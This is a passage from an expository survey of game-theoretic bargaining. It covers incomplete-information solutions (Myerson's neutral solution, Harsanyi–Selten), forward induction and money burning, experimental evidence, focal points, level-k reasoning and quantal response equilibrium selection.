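An extra dollar for the high-quality seller costs the buyer 40 cents directly, because he pays it with probability 0.4. It also makes lying more attractive, so the chance of trade at high quality must fall by 20 percentage points, which costs him another 40 cents. An extra dollar for the low-quality seller costs the buyer 60 cents directly but makes lying less attractive, so trade can happen more often, which saves him 40 cents.

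Myerson (1979) applied the generalised product to all incentive-compatible plans. In this example, the product b × h^0.4 × l^0.6 is largest over those plans at b = 1.50, h = 0.75 and l = 4.50. The low-quality seller always sells, at a price of 4.50 dollars. The high-quality seller sells for 6 dollars, but only 75 per cent of the time.

### A hidden disagreement payoff

Harsanyi and Selten returned to private information in their 1988 book and applied their general theory to it. Suppose two risk-neutral players play the unanimity game for 100 dollars. Player 1 gets nothing if they disagree. Player 2 is equally likely to be weak, with a disagreement payoff of zero, or strong, with a disagreement payoff of *a* dollars. Only player 2 knows which type he is.

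If both types are to reach agreement, player 1 has to name a share s for player 2 that is larger than a. She gives each type's likely response a weight equal to its probability, so when she compares two neighbouring shares, the risk-dominant one has the larger value of

(100 − s) × s^0.5 × (s − a)^0.5,

which is the generalised Nash product. Player 2's share therefore rises with a, from 50 dollars at a = 0 to 56 at a = 20, 75 at a = 60 and 87 at a = 80. The weak type gets the same share as the strong one.

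There is also an equilibrium in which player 1 and the weak type agree on 50–50 and the strong type holds out. The tracing procedure selects between the two:

- At a = 80, player 1 first plans to name 87 for player 2, while the weak type plans to name 50. The weak type switches at t = 0.04, before player 1 would have switched at t = 0.07. Everyone settles on 87.
- At a = 82, player 1 switches first, at t = 0.03. She and the weak type settle on 50–50, and the strong type keeps his 82 dollars.

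The change comes at about 81 dollars. Above it, bargaining fails half the time, although an agreement could still make both players better off.

The generalised product does not produce this result. If we restrict it to fixed divisions, it cannot select 50–50 when a is above 50, because the strong type would gain nothing and the product would be zero. If we apply it to all incentive-compatible plans, bargaining starts to fail at a lower payoff, with the strong type reaching agreement only some of the time above a = 60. From a = 67, he reaches agreement half the time and takes the whole 100 dollars when he does.

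Selten's 1995 measure of risk dominance, which weights players by their influence on each other, comes closer to the 1972 solution. Here player 1 alone influences both types, and each type influences her in proportion to its probability. If player 1's weight is accordingly one half and each type's weight is half its probability, the measure equals half the logarithm of the ratio of the two generalised products, so it ranks any two shares above a as the generalised product does. The share that both types should accept is therefore the same under risk dominance and the product, but the full 1988 theory can still select an equilibrium that leaves the strong type out.

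### Myerson's neutral solution

In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Myerson (1984) proposed a different generalisation of the Nash solution, based on three axioms. The first, probability invariance, is in effect an objection to the generalised product, because a person's choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities and so can't reveal the two separately.

Suppose we describe the buyer in Salamanca's example as thinking the two qualities are equally likely, and compensate by multiplying his utilities by 0.8 when the quality is high and by 1.2 when it is low. His expected utility from every plan stays the same. But the exponents in the generalised product are now 0.5 and 0.5, which changes the solution. The high-quality seller's gain rises from 0.75 to 0.94, and the low-quality seller's falls from 4.50 to 3.75. Under Myerson's axiom, a change of description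 that affects nobody's choices cannot affect the solution.

The second axiom, random dictatorship, starts from the plan each player would demand if they could dictate it, subject to the other's consent. If both demands are clear, and choosing the dictator by coin toss gives an efficient result on average, that result is a solution.

An informed player has no obvious demand to make, because demanding what she prefers can reveal what she knows. In the example, the seller could insist on a fixed price of 7 dollars, which gives her 2 dollars if the quality is high and 7 if it is low. Or she could report the quality and ask for the buyer's full value, 10 dollars for high quality and 5 for low, with trade only half the time after a report of high quality. This gives her 2.50 dollars if the quality is high and 5 if it is low. So she prefers the second plan if the quality is high and the first if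 it is low. But if she always demanded the plan she preferred, a demand for 7 dollars would reveal that the quality was low, and the buyer would refuse to pay 7 dollars for something worth 5.

Both types of seller therefore have to make the same demand. Myerson argued in 1983 that they should ask for the buyer's full value. The buyer can accept this plan whatever he infers about the quality, and no other incentive-compatible plan is better for both types. Myerson called a plan with these two properties a strong solution.

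The buyer has no private information, so his demand is simpler. If he dictated the terms, he would offer almost nothing and buy only when the quality is low, for an average gain of 3 dollars. Tossing a coin to decide whether the buyer or the seller dictates the terms gives the high-quality seller 1.25, the low-quality seller 2.50 and the buyer 1.50. This satisfies the equation for the best plans, so it is a neutral solution. The table compares it with the 1972 product and with a fixed price that gives the buyer the same gain.

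| | Fixed price of 5.50 | 1972 product | Neutral solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality seller's gain | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Low-quality seller's gain | 5.50 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Buyer's gain | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Chance of trade at high quality | 100% | 75% | 25% |

The neutral solution favours the high-quality seller because the low-quality type wants to imitate her. Myerson expressed this through virtual utility, which adjusts a type's utility to reflect the constraint that other types must not gain by imitating it. The high-quality seller's virtual utility is twice her own gain minus what the low-quality seller would gain from the same terms. At a price of p, that is 2(p − 5) − p = p − 10, so she bargains as if the object were worth 10 dollars to her instead of 5. Trade then creates no virtual gain at high quality but still creates a gain of 5 dollars at low quality. The neutral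 solution divides the virtual gain equally in both cases.

In other problems, a player may have no strong solution, or random dictatorship may give an inefficient result. The third axiom, on extensions, covers these cases. It serves the same purpose as Nash's independence axiom, but private information complicates it because, as Salamanca explains, options that the players would never use can still change their incentives to tell the truth. Virtual utility identifies which options we can add without changing those incentives. A plan is a solution if it remains efficient in such an extended problem and matches the result of random dictatorship there.

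The definition also has to include certain limits of such plans to guarantee that a solution exists. The axioms determine a set of solutions that may contain more than one, so two players who both accept Myerson's theory may need a further rule to choose the same one.

### Tests and objections

De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, provide some support for Myerson's solution from an explicit two-stage bargaining game. Under mild conditions, as the frictions in the game vanish, every limit that is efficient, given what each type knows, belongs to that solution. However, they assume that private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the players carry out the agreement, so their result does not cover Salamanca's seller, whose claims nobody can check.

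Kim (2017) uses the neutral solution to model which mediator two bargainers would choose when each may be strong or weak. Every type proposes the mediator that the strong type prefers, because any other proposal would reveal weakness. Before the players learned their types, both would have preferred a different mediator.

Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, object to solutions that leave gains unused. In Salamanca's example, when the high-quality seller fails to sell, both players know that the object is worth 5 dollars more to the buyer, so they have good reason to reopen the talks. But if a low-quality seller expects the talks to reopen, she will claim high quality, and the plan is no longer incentive compatible.

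Requiring efficiency also has a drawback, because it can prevent the outcome from reflecting the players' attitudes to risk. Suppose two players bargain over who gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. If player 1 is known to be risk-neutral and player 2 to have square-root utility, the Nash solution gives player 2 the dollar with probability 62.5 per cent. His dislike of risk helps him because it makes the certain 25 cents more attractive relative to a gamble. If attitudes to risk are private, however, either player could claim to be cautious. Van Damme and Lang show that if both players are then known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, the coin toss is the only efficient result that treats them alike.

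They prove more generally that when only the disagreement payoffs are private, an efficient plan must give every type of a player the same expected utility from the agreement. This holds if the efficient frontier is a straight line and every combination of types is possible, even when the players' types are strongly correlated. The result contradicts the common advice to improve one's alternative to an agreement, since a better alternative that the other side cannot observe may not bring better terms. The 1972 solution and Myerson's solution generally respond to private disagreement payoffs, so they are not fully efficient. Van Damme and Lang conclude that no good solution yet exists for players who cannot commit not to renegotiate.

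They also question the splitting axiom. In one of their examples, a compromise worth 0.7 to each player is available, and a strong player almost always faces a weak one. If each player has only a strong and a weak type, no efficient plan can treat the types differently. But if we split the strong type into two copies, a plan can depend on the copies' names. When both players claim to be strong, player 1 gets her favourite outcome if the names differ, and player 2 gets his if they match. A weak player who claims to be strong therefore expects about 0.5, as in a coin toss, and does better by admitting weakness, which gives 0.58. Strong players get about 0.75. An open coin toss would be inefficient because the compromise is available, but here each pair of names leads to an efficient outcome. Splitting a type can therefore change which results are possible, even though the names carry no information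 about preferences.

Experiments give a further reason for caution. In *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*, Mitzkewitz (2018) applies the Harsanyi–Selten theory to a class of simple signalling games, in which one player's move can reveal private information, and finds a unique solution in all but exceptional cases. The same work also reports experiments, conducted with Rosemarie Nagel, on two versions of an ultimatum game with private information. Game theory predicts very similar results for both versions, but subjects behaved significantly differently. A theory based on what people expected and considered fair explained the results well.

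## Forward induction and burning money

In the previous section's bargaining problems, a demand could reveal a player's private information. A move can also reveal what a player plans to do next, even when nobody has private information. Forward induction means interpreting an opponent's earlier move as part of a rational plan for the whole game. It can select an equilibrium when the bargaining problem itself gives no reason to favour either player.

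### Declining a sure payoff

Suppose two players play a unanimity game with two possible divisions. One gives player 1 a utility of 3 and player 2 a utility of 1, and the other gives them 1 and 3. Each player either insists, by naming the division he or she prefers, or yields, by naming the other.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 yields | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

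The players' positions are symmetric, so risk dominance gives a tie. Van Damme discusses a version in which player 1 can first end the game by taking a sure payoff of 2, leaving player 2 with nothing.

In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the 2 because player 2 plans to insist. But if she turns it down, yielding could give her at most 1, so her refusal makes sense only if she plans to insist and hopes for 3. Player 2 can work this out, so he should yield and take 1 instead of nothing. She can anticipate this, so she should turn down the 2 and get 3.

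The outside option helps player 1 here because she turns it down, whereas in the models of outside options discussed earlier, an option helps a player who can credibly threaten to take it. An option worth only 0.5 would not have this effect, since a player who planned to yield might decline it too.

### A signal or a mistake?

Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives the opposite answer. Because a solution can depend only on a game's structure, the theory requires subgame consistency, meaning that the bargaining game must have the same solution whether or not player 1 has just turned down a sure payoff. The solution must also treat the two players alike, so each insists with probability 0.75 and expects a payoff of 0.75. Player 1 therefore takes the sure payoff of 2. If she turns it down, player 2 must treat this as an error unrelated to her next choice, and he still insists with probability 0.75.

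Harsanyi and Selten assume that an unexpected move is a mistake, unrelated to what the player does later. Forward induction assumes that player 2 looks for a rational explanation before he concludes that player 1 has made a mistake. He must also know her payoffs, because if he suspects that the sure payoff was worth less than 1 to her, her refusal is no evidence that she will insist. Player 1 must trust him to draw the right conclusion, because declining the 2 is worthwhile only if the chance that he yields is above two-thirds.

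Even slight doubts about payoffs can block the argument. Dekel and Fudenberg's cautious procedure, described earlier, removes player 1's plan to decline the 2 and then yield, which is always worse than taking the 2. But it does not then remove player 2's plan to insist. If player 1 takes the 2, player 2's plan does not affect player 2's payoff, so insisting is only weakly dominated, and after the first round the procedure removes only strictly dominated plans.

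Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who developed the idea of forward induction in 1986, also supported it in a different way, arguing that a solution should not change when we list a random mixture of a player's existing strategies as a separate strategy. Suppose that after turning down the immediate 2, player 1 can also choose a lottery that gives her the 2 with probability 0.75 and otherwise makes her insist. The lottery gives her 2.25 on average if player 2 yields and 1.5 if he insists. Yielding gives her less in both cases, 0 and 1 respectively, so she will never yield.

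Player 2 can now rule out that player 1 will yield, without asking why she turned down the 2. Whether she insists or chooses the lottery, his best reply is to yield, so she gets 3. Anyone who thinks the extra lottery leaves the game essentially unchanged must accept the same result in the original game. Harsanyi and Selten can reply that the lottery changes the structure of the game that follows the refusal, so that game's solution can change too.

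Forward induction also makes it harder to recommend exactly one strategy to each player. In another of van Damme's examples, player 1 can take a sure 2 or play a game in which she wins 1 if the players' choices match and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. She will take the 2, since both of her ways of playing the game are dominated. But the order in which we eliminate them determines which plan remains for player 2 in case she does play. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore allowed a solution to be a set of equilibria.

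### Burning money

Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, showed that a player can benefit just from being able to destroy some of her own payoff. Van Damme had independently found a similar example. Suppose player 1 no longer has a sure payoff to fall back on, but can publicly burn 1 unit of utility before the players choose their divisions.

1. If she burns and then yields, she gets at most 0. Without burning, she can secure 0.75 on average by insisting a quarter of the time and yielding otherwise. So she will not burn and then yield.
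2. If player 2 sees her burn, he concludes that she will insist, and he yields. Burning would therefore give her 3 − 1 = 2.
3. If she does not burn and then yields, she gets at most 1. She could get 2 by burning, so she will not do this either.
4. If player 2 sees that she has not burned, he again concludes that she will insist, and he yields. She gets 3 without burning anything.

The last step requires the most from player 2. Player 1 might have kept her money because she never thought of burning it, so player 2 must be confident that she has followed the first three steps and expects him to have followed them too.

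Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that the result holds whenever the player who can burn money has a single favourite outcome, that outcome is a strict equilibrium, and she can burn in small enough steps. Their theorem applies to the unanimity version of the 100-dollar example if the players must name whole dollars and leave each other at least one dollar. If only player 1 can burn money, in steps of 50 cents, she gets 99 dollars.

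To see why, suppose she burned $98.50. Only the 99–1 division could then give her a gain, so player 2 would agree to it and she would be 50 cents better off. If she burned $98 and named 98–2, she would gain nothing, so if she burns $98 she must also intend to name 99–1. The same reasoning applies to $97.50 and to every smaller amount, including zero. It takes 198 such inferences to conclude that she gets $99 without burning anything.

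This result has little to do with the considerations that led to the Nash solution. Player 2's attitude to risk no longer matters, as long as he prefers one dollar to nothing. If he were the only one who could burn money in small enough steps, he would get the 99 dollars.

### When both players can burn

In practice, both players can usually incur costs. Ben-Porath and Dekel show that if the players burn money one after the other, the last to burn has the advantage. By then, whatever the first player burned is gone, and only the second can still burn money.

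If both players can burn money simultaneously, forward induction may not select an equilibrium, even when they want the same outcome. Ben-Porath and Dekel consider a stag hunt in which each player gets 9 at the efficient equilibrium and 6 at the safe one. If only one player can burn 1.5, forward induction selects the efficient equilibrium. If both can, they may both burn and then play safe, which leaves each with 4.5. This can happen if each expects cooperation only after burning alone.

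The possibility of burning also undermines the signal in the outside-option game. Suppose player 2 can burn 1 after player 1 turns down the 2 and before they choose their divisions. If he burned and then yielded, he would get at most 0, so burning would show that he intends to insist. Her best reply would be to yield for a payoff of 1, so she does better to take the 2 at the start. Player 2 then gets nothing, although he would have got 1 if he had been unable to burn.

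An opponent cannot undermine a signal of private information in this way. An employer who burns money may cast doubt on a worker's resolve to hold out for a high wage, but not on the worker's qualifications.

Sometimes the setting does determine who can send the signal. In Ben-Porath and Dekel's example, a worker chooses how much education to buy before bargaining with a firm. The worker is worth 1 or 2 to the firm, depending on ability, and education does not affect this value. Both then name a wage simultaneously, in steps of 0.1. Forward induction leaves only the outcome in which the less able worker gets 0.9 and the more able one gets 1.9. Only the more able worker buys education. Both get almost their full value because either could have bought more education to back a higher wage demand.

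### Delay as a sign of toughness

Delay gives bargainers who can try again a natural way to burn money. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, studies a demand game with two rounds. If the first demands are incompatible, the players make new ones, but the delay makes any agreement worth less. If they fail again, they get nothing. Dekel has in mind representatives who cannot respond to a new offer until they have consulted the people they represent.

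Suppose the players in the 100-dollar example expect to agree on the Nash solution at once, and each has a discount factor of 0.9. If player 1 demands more and forces a second round, she gives up 66.7 dollars now. This makes sense only if she expects more than 66.7/0.9 = 74.1 dollars in the second round. By forward induction, player 2 should conclude that she will demand more than 74.1 dollars, and should therefore concede, so she gains by refusing the original agreement. Player 2 could use the same tactic, hoping for more than 41.2 dollars in the second round.

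An agreement is safe from this argument only if neither player could possibly gain by waiting. Each must therefore get more than δ times his or her highest possible utility, where δ is the discount factor. Dekel proves that the efficient outcomes that satisfy strategic stability, Kohlberg and Mertens's formal criterion, are exactly those that meet this condition.

| Discount factor | Efficient agreements that remain (player 1's dollars) |
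|---|---|
| 0.3 | Between 30 and 91 |
| 0.5 | Between 50 and 75 |
| 0.6 | Between 60 and 64 |
| 0.7 | None |

As the players become more patient, the range shrinks towards the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 61.8 dollars for player 1, which is the last efficient agreement to disappear. The Nash solution disappears earlier, at a discount factor of 0.58, because it gives player 2 only 57.7 per cent of his best case.

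With more patient players, a stable outcome still exists, but it is always inefficient. In Rubinstein's alternating offers, by contrast, players agree immediately, and patience brings their agreement closer to the Nash solution. Dekel notes that some subgame-perfect equilibria of his game give both patient players more than any stable outcome, so forward induction conflicts with payoff dominance in this game.

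The result does not carry over directly to longer negotiations. In a three-round example, Dekel shows that an efficient agreement can be stable however patient the players are. A player who refuses an agreement in the first round may be planning to hold out for more in the second round or the third, so the opponent does not know when to give way. Dekel suggests that if his results seem unreasonable, other uses of forward induction may need a better justification.

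### Experiments

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested the outside-option argument in a bargaining game like the one above. Offering the option to one player changed how people played, but they found "only limited support" for forward induction. They attribute part of the change to only one player having the option, which made one of the two equilibria stand out. An option too small to signal anything could also have that effect.

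Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, report an experiment that Selten helped to design, in which forward induction and the Harsanyi–Selten theory make different predictions. Two players each chose between splitting 12 points equally and giving 9 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. If their choices differed, both got nothing. In about half of the plays, chosen at random, player 1 could take 7 points instead of bargaining, in which case player 2 got 4. Forward induction predicts that player 1 will decline the 7 points and get 9, while the Harsanyi–Selten theory predicts that she will take the 7 because she expects only 6 from bargaining.

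In 1989 and 1990, 154 students were divided among 13 sessions of 50 rounds. When the option was available, player 1 took it 88 per cent of the time, and fewer than 2 per cent of plays ended in the forward-induction outcome. But play in the bargaining game was different when player 1 had turned down the option.

| | No option available | Option declined |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 named 9–3 | 11% | 57% |
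| Player 2 named 9–3 | 4% | 18% |
| Agreement on 6–6 | 86% | 38% |
| No agreement | 14% | 49% |

Harsanyi and Selten's theory therefore predicted the main outcome well, but subjects did not treat the two bargaining games as identical. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because player 1 declined the option only about 225 times. A player 1 who declined it and asked for 9 points needed player 2 to agree at least 78 per cent of the time for this to be worthwhile. Player 2 agreed only 18 per cent of the time, so the expected payoff was just 1.6 points.

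Concern for fairness could explain this failure as well as a missed signal. If more than 22 per cent of people in player 2's position would rather both players get nothing than accept 3 points while player 1 gets 9, player 1 should take the 7 points even if everyone else understands her signal. Balkenborg and Nagel cite estimates of 40 to 70 per cent from other experiments. They note that forward induction has predicted play better in games without an equal division, though it often does worse when subjects see the game as a payoff table instead of a sequence of moves.

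Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, also found that presentation mattered when they tested the option to burn money. Subjects who could burn money gained no advantage when the game appeared as a table. They gained one when it appeared as a sequence of moves, but a control treatment suggested that this advantage came from moving first, not from forward induction. The opponent may give way to whoever has already acted, whether or not that player could have burned money.

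## What people play: focal points, quantal response and level-k models

Forward induction and most of the other theories so far describe how rational players should choose if they all accept the same theory. The models in this section instead predict which division people will choose. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. If people usually divide money equally, that is useful to know when bargaining with them, but it does not show that rational players would do the same.

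### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate on a focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone. In one of his informal questionnaires, 40 people imagined playing the demand game for 100 dollars, and 36 of them claimed 50 dollars.

That result fits nearly every theory, because the players' positions were identical. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf distinguished between the theories in 1979 with binary lottery games, in which two players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, and the prizes can differ. Players who care only about their own winnings want as many tickets as possible, whatever their attitude to risk, so the tickets measure their utility. A larger prize only changes the units of that measure. Nash's axioms therefore imply that the players should take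 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whether or not they know them.

Players who knew only their own prize divided the lottery tickets about equally. When they knew both prizes, agreements shifted towards equal expected winnings, which means more tickets for the player with the smaller prize.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested how agreements depended on which player knew both prizes. One player could win $20 and the other $5. Splitting the lottery tickets equally would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a 20–80 split would give each of them $4. Agreements moved towards 20–80 when the $5 player knew both prizes, but stayed close to an equal split of tickets when only the $20 player did. This makes sense if a focal point works as an argument in the negotiation, because only the $5 player gains by proposing equal winnings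 and must know both prizes to do so.

A defender of Nash could reply that the players also cared about each other's winnings, in which case the tickets did not measure their utility. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, regards the questions these experiments raise about bargaining theory as unresolved.

Precedent can also create a focal point. In a 1983 experiment by Roth and Françoise Schoumaker, subjects first bargained against a computer program without knowing it was one. The program settled on either equal tickets or equal winnings. When the subjects later bargained with each other, they tended to keep to the division they were used to.

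In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) conditioned groups of subjects playing Nash's demand game to use one of four bargaining solutions, including Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and then let them play for an extended period. The median subject eventually behaved as though optimising, often down to the last penny. Afterwards, subjects tended to describe the division their own group had reached as fair, so a sense of fairness may partly result from a convention as well as cause it. In an experiment by Ortmann and co-authors, some communities developed unequal conventions even though all the subjects had started in the same position.

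### Equality and disagreement payoffs

Equal division loses some of its appeal when it lowers the players' total earnings. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* gives the example of two players who can earn 40 each, or 30 and 80. In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (2018), Fabio Galeotti, Maria Montero and Anders Poulsen found that subjects avoided equal earnings when another agreement was better for both. Many pairs also chose an unequal division with a larger total over an efficient equal one. Adding another option could make an agreement more popular by turning it into a compromise, which violates Nash's independence axiom.

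People also respond less to disagreement payoffs than the Nash solution implies. If both players are risk-neutral, an extra dollar of disagreement payoff should raise a player's share by 50 cents and lower the other's by the same amount. In a 2013 experiment, Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich varied these payoffs and told both players the amounts. Shares moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than 50 cents per dollar. This happened in both the demand game and free-form bargaining, and with both of the sums that players divided, one four times the other.

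Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion cannot explain the weak response, but that concern for the other player's payoff can. This concern is compatible with risk dominance. Kamijo suggests applying his theorem on the demand game to players who care about fairness, but the theorist then has to know how much they care.

### Labels that do not change the payoffs

People may choose equal division because they like equality, so it is difficult to show that its prominence matters. They are much less likely to prefer one label to another for its own sake. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* gives this as one reason most experiments on focal points vary the labels and keep the payoffs fixed.

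In 2013, Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui showed pairs of subjects a screen with valuable objects placed between two bases, one for each player. Each player claimed objects without communicating, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. Subjects tended to claim the objects closest to their own base. This helped them coordinate even when it gave one of them less than the other.

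Labels were less effective in an experiment by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008). Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they chose the same letter, which makes this a unanimity game with two possible agreements. In the first version, both agreements paid each player 5 dollars. In the others, X paid player 1 less than player 2, and Y reversed the payoffs. The last column gives the chance that two players drawn at random would agree.

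| Payoffs if both choose X | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A 10-cent difference between the two players' payoffs made agreement less likely than if both had tossed a coin. With that difference, most players chose the letter that paid the other player more. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the letter that paid themselves more.

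The contrast with Isoni's experiment may arise because sharing out objects suggests that each player should take some, whereas choosing a letter does not suggest any division.

### Level-k reasoning

Crawford and his co-authors explained their results with a level-k model, in which each player assumes that the opponent reasons one step less and plays the best reply. A level-0 player does not reason about the opponent and may choose at random. A level-1 player plays the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Players can be wrong about each other, so they need not reach an equilibrium.

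In the 100-dollar example, suppose level-0 players demand any amount between 0 and 100 dollars with equal probability.

1. If a level-1 player 1 demands x, the chance that the demands are compatible is (100 − x)/100. She maximises x(100 − x) and demands 50 dollars.
2. A level-1 player 2 who demands y maximises √y × (100 − y), and so demands 33.3 dollars. He asks for less because his square-root utility makes him more cautious.
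3. A level-2 player 1 expects him to demand 33.3, so she demands 66.7.
4. A level-2 player 2 expects her to demand 50, so he demands 50 too.

The result depends on who meets whom:

| | Player 2 at level 1 demands 33.3 | Player 2 at level 2 demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at level 1 demands 50 | 16.7 dollars unclaimed | Equal division |
| Player 1 at level 2 demands 66.7 | Nash solution | No agreement |

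Further levels of reasoning do not make the demands converge. A level-3 player 1 expects a demand of 50 and demands 50, while a level-3 player 2 expects a demand of 66.7 and demands 33.3. These are the same demands as at level 1, and at all higher levels each player's demand keeps alternating between its level-1 and level-2 values.

If each player is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 2, bargaining fails a quarter of the time, and the players lose an average of 29 of the 100 dollars. This prediction does not imply that a well-informed player should imitate either level. Player 1 could demand 50 and always get it, while demanding 66.7 would succeed only half the time and earn her 33.3 on average.

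The Nash solution appears in the table partly because of how level-0 players choose. Suppose they instead pick a level of *utility* at random, between zero and the most they could get. If player 1 demands x, the chance that player 2's demand is compatible is now √(100 − x)/10. She maximises x√(100 − x), which is the Nash product, and demands 66.7. Player 1's utility is her money, so player 2's calculation does not change and he still demands 33.3. Both players reach the Nash solution at level 1 and stay there at every higher level. The model therefore predicts frequent failure if level-0 players pick a random number of dollars, and perfect agreement if they pick a random amount of utility.

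Crawford and his co-authors also needed a specific assumption about level-0 players, which is that when the payoffs differ, they choose the letter that pays them more with a probability p slightly above one half. With a difference of 10 cents, a level-1 player prefers to give way if 5p > 5.10(1 − p), that is, if p is above 0.505. With a difference of a dollar, she prefers to insist if p is below 0.545. A value between these limits, with most players at level 1, reproduces the reversal in the table. But the explanation depends on this narrow range, and the rules of the game don't determine p.

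Games designed to reveal level-k reasoning provide better evidence of it. In a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein studied in 2012, each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player also receives a bonus of 20 shekels for requesting exactly one shekel less than the other player. If level-0 players request 20, the next three levels request 19, 18 and 17. About three-quarters of the subjects chose one of these three numbers.

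Success in one game may not carry over to others. The cognitive hierarchy model, in which players best-respond to a mixture of all the lower levels, did not predict well across the 1,500 games in Manning and Horton's test. Their language-model agents gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as this model did. The agents' margin over the Harsanyi–Selten benchmark was slightly smaller, so by this measure the cognitive hierarchy model predicted slightly worse than the equilibrium theory. The idea of levels was still useful in designing the agents, whose instructions described different degrees of strategic reasoning, in proportions chosen to fit the data from Arad and Rubinstein's game.

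### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a different model of imperfect play in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often, but not always, and have correct beliefs about how often the other player chooses each action. The usual version is the logit equilibrium, in which

probability of an action = e^(λ × its expected payoff) / the sum of e^(λ × expected payoff) over all the player's actions.

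The parameter λ measures how precisely people choose. They choose at random when λ is 0 and almost always choose the best action when λ is large. If payoffs are in dollars and λ is 0.7, a player with two actions chooses the better one 67 per cent of the time when it is worth a dollar more than the other.

The model can be fitted to Crawford's data. When the payoffs were 5 and 10 dollars, players chose the letter that paid them more 62 per cent of the time, averaged over both roles. A player who expects the other to do the same gets an average of 10 × 0.38 = 3.80 dollars from insisting and 5 × 0.62 = 3.10 dollars from giving way. For this difference of 70 cents, the logit formula gives a 62 per cent chance of insisting if λ is 0.7.

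With the same λ, in the equilibrium that treats the players alike, they insist 53 per cent of the time when the payoffs are 5 and 6 dollars, and 50 per cent when they are 5 and 5.10. The actual figures were 64 and 25 per cent. No other value of λ can explain the 25 per cent. Player 1 usually chose X, but in equilibrium he should do so only if player 2 chooses X more than 50.5 per cent of the time, and player 2 chose it only 28 per cent of the time. The model fails because it assumes that players have correct beliefs about each other's choices, an assumption that level-k models drop.

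The logit equilibrium fits some other experiments better. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, reports that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted it with surprising success to four earlier experiments in which people did not play a Nash equilibrium. The bargaining studies Zhang lists, by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt and by Kang-Oh Yi, apply the model to alternating offers and the ultimatum game, not to simultaneous demands.

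A good fit can mean little if the theorist can choose any error distribution. Philip Haile and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on that distribution, a quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of choices in any game of this kind. The logit formula is much more restrictive, but λ still has to be estimated from data. Zhang notes that estimates of λ usually rise as people gain experience and vary considerably between experiments.

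The estimation method also matters. Bland and Turocy (2024) compare two approaches. One computes the equilibrium for each λ and finds the λ whose equilibrium best fits the observed choices. The other calculates a player's expected payoffs from the observed choices of their opponents, then estimates how precisely the player responded to those payoffs.

### Following the path to one equilibrium

Quantal response can also select an equilibrium without an estimate of λ. At λ = 0 there is only one logit equilibrium, in which everyone chooses at random. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game, a single path leads from this point to one Nash equilibrium as λ grows without limit, though λ may fall for a while along the way. One interpretation is that players start out confused and choose more precisely as they learn. The method resembles Harsanyi's tracing procedure, but it starts from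 random play instead of from guesses based on the game.

In 2005 Theodore Turocy claimed that in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the path always leads to the risk-dominant one. Zhang found a mistake in the proof, and Zhang and Hofbauer published the correction in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016). *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) still repeats the original claim. The claim is true when both players prefer the same equilibrium against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, but in bargaining over two efficient divisions, they prefer different ones.

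The earlier choice between division A (80 dollars for player 1 and 20 for player 2) and division B (40 and 60) shows the difference. If player 2's utility is the square root of his money, the path leads to A, which is also risk-dominant. Multiplying his utilities by 20 doesn't change his preferences, and A still has the larger Nash product, but the path now leads to B. By Zhang's formula, the path switches to B when the multiplier is about 15.

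This happens because λ is the same for both players. A player with larger utility numbers responds more sharply to the same differences in preference, so they settle on a favourite division while the other is still choosing almost at random. The other player then has a reason to follow. Zhang shows that, in the limit, only the preferences of the player with the larger numbers matter.

Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, make it possible to calculate the effect for the whole unanimity game. They replace logit errors with a sum of logarithms like the one in Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure, then reduce the sum's relative weight step by step. With two players, the path leads to the agreement with the largest *sum* of the square roots of their utilities. The table applies this rule to the 100-dollar example in whole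 dollars.

| Player 2's utility | Player 1's dollars under this rule | Player 1's dollars under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| √money | 92 | 67 |
| 10 × √money | 69 | 67 |
| 100 × √money | 26 | 67 |

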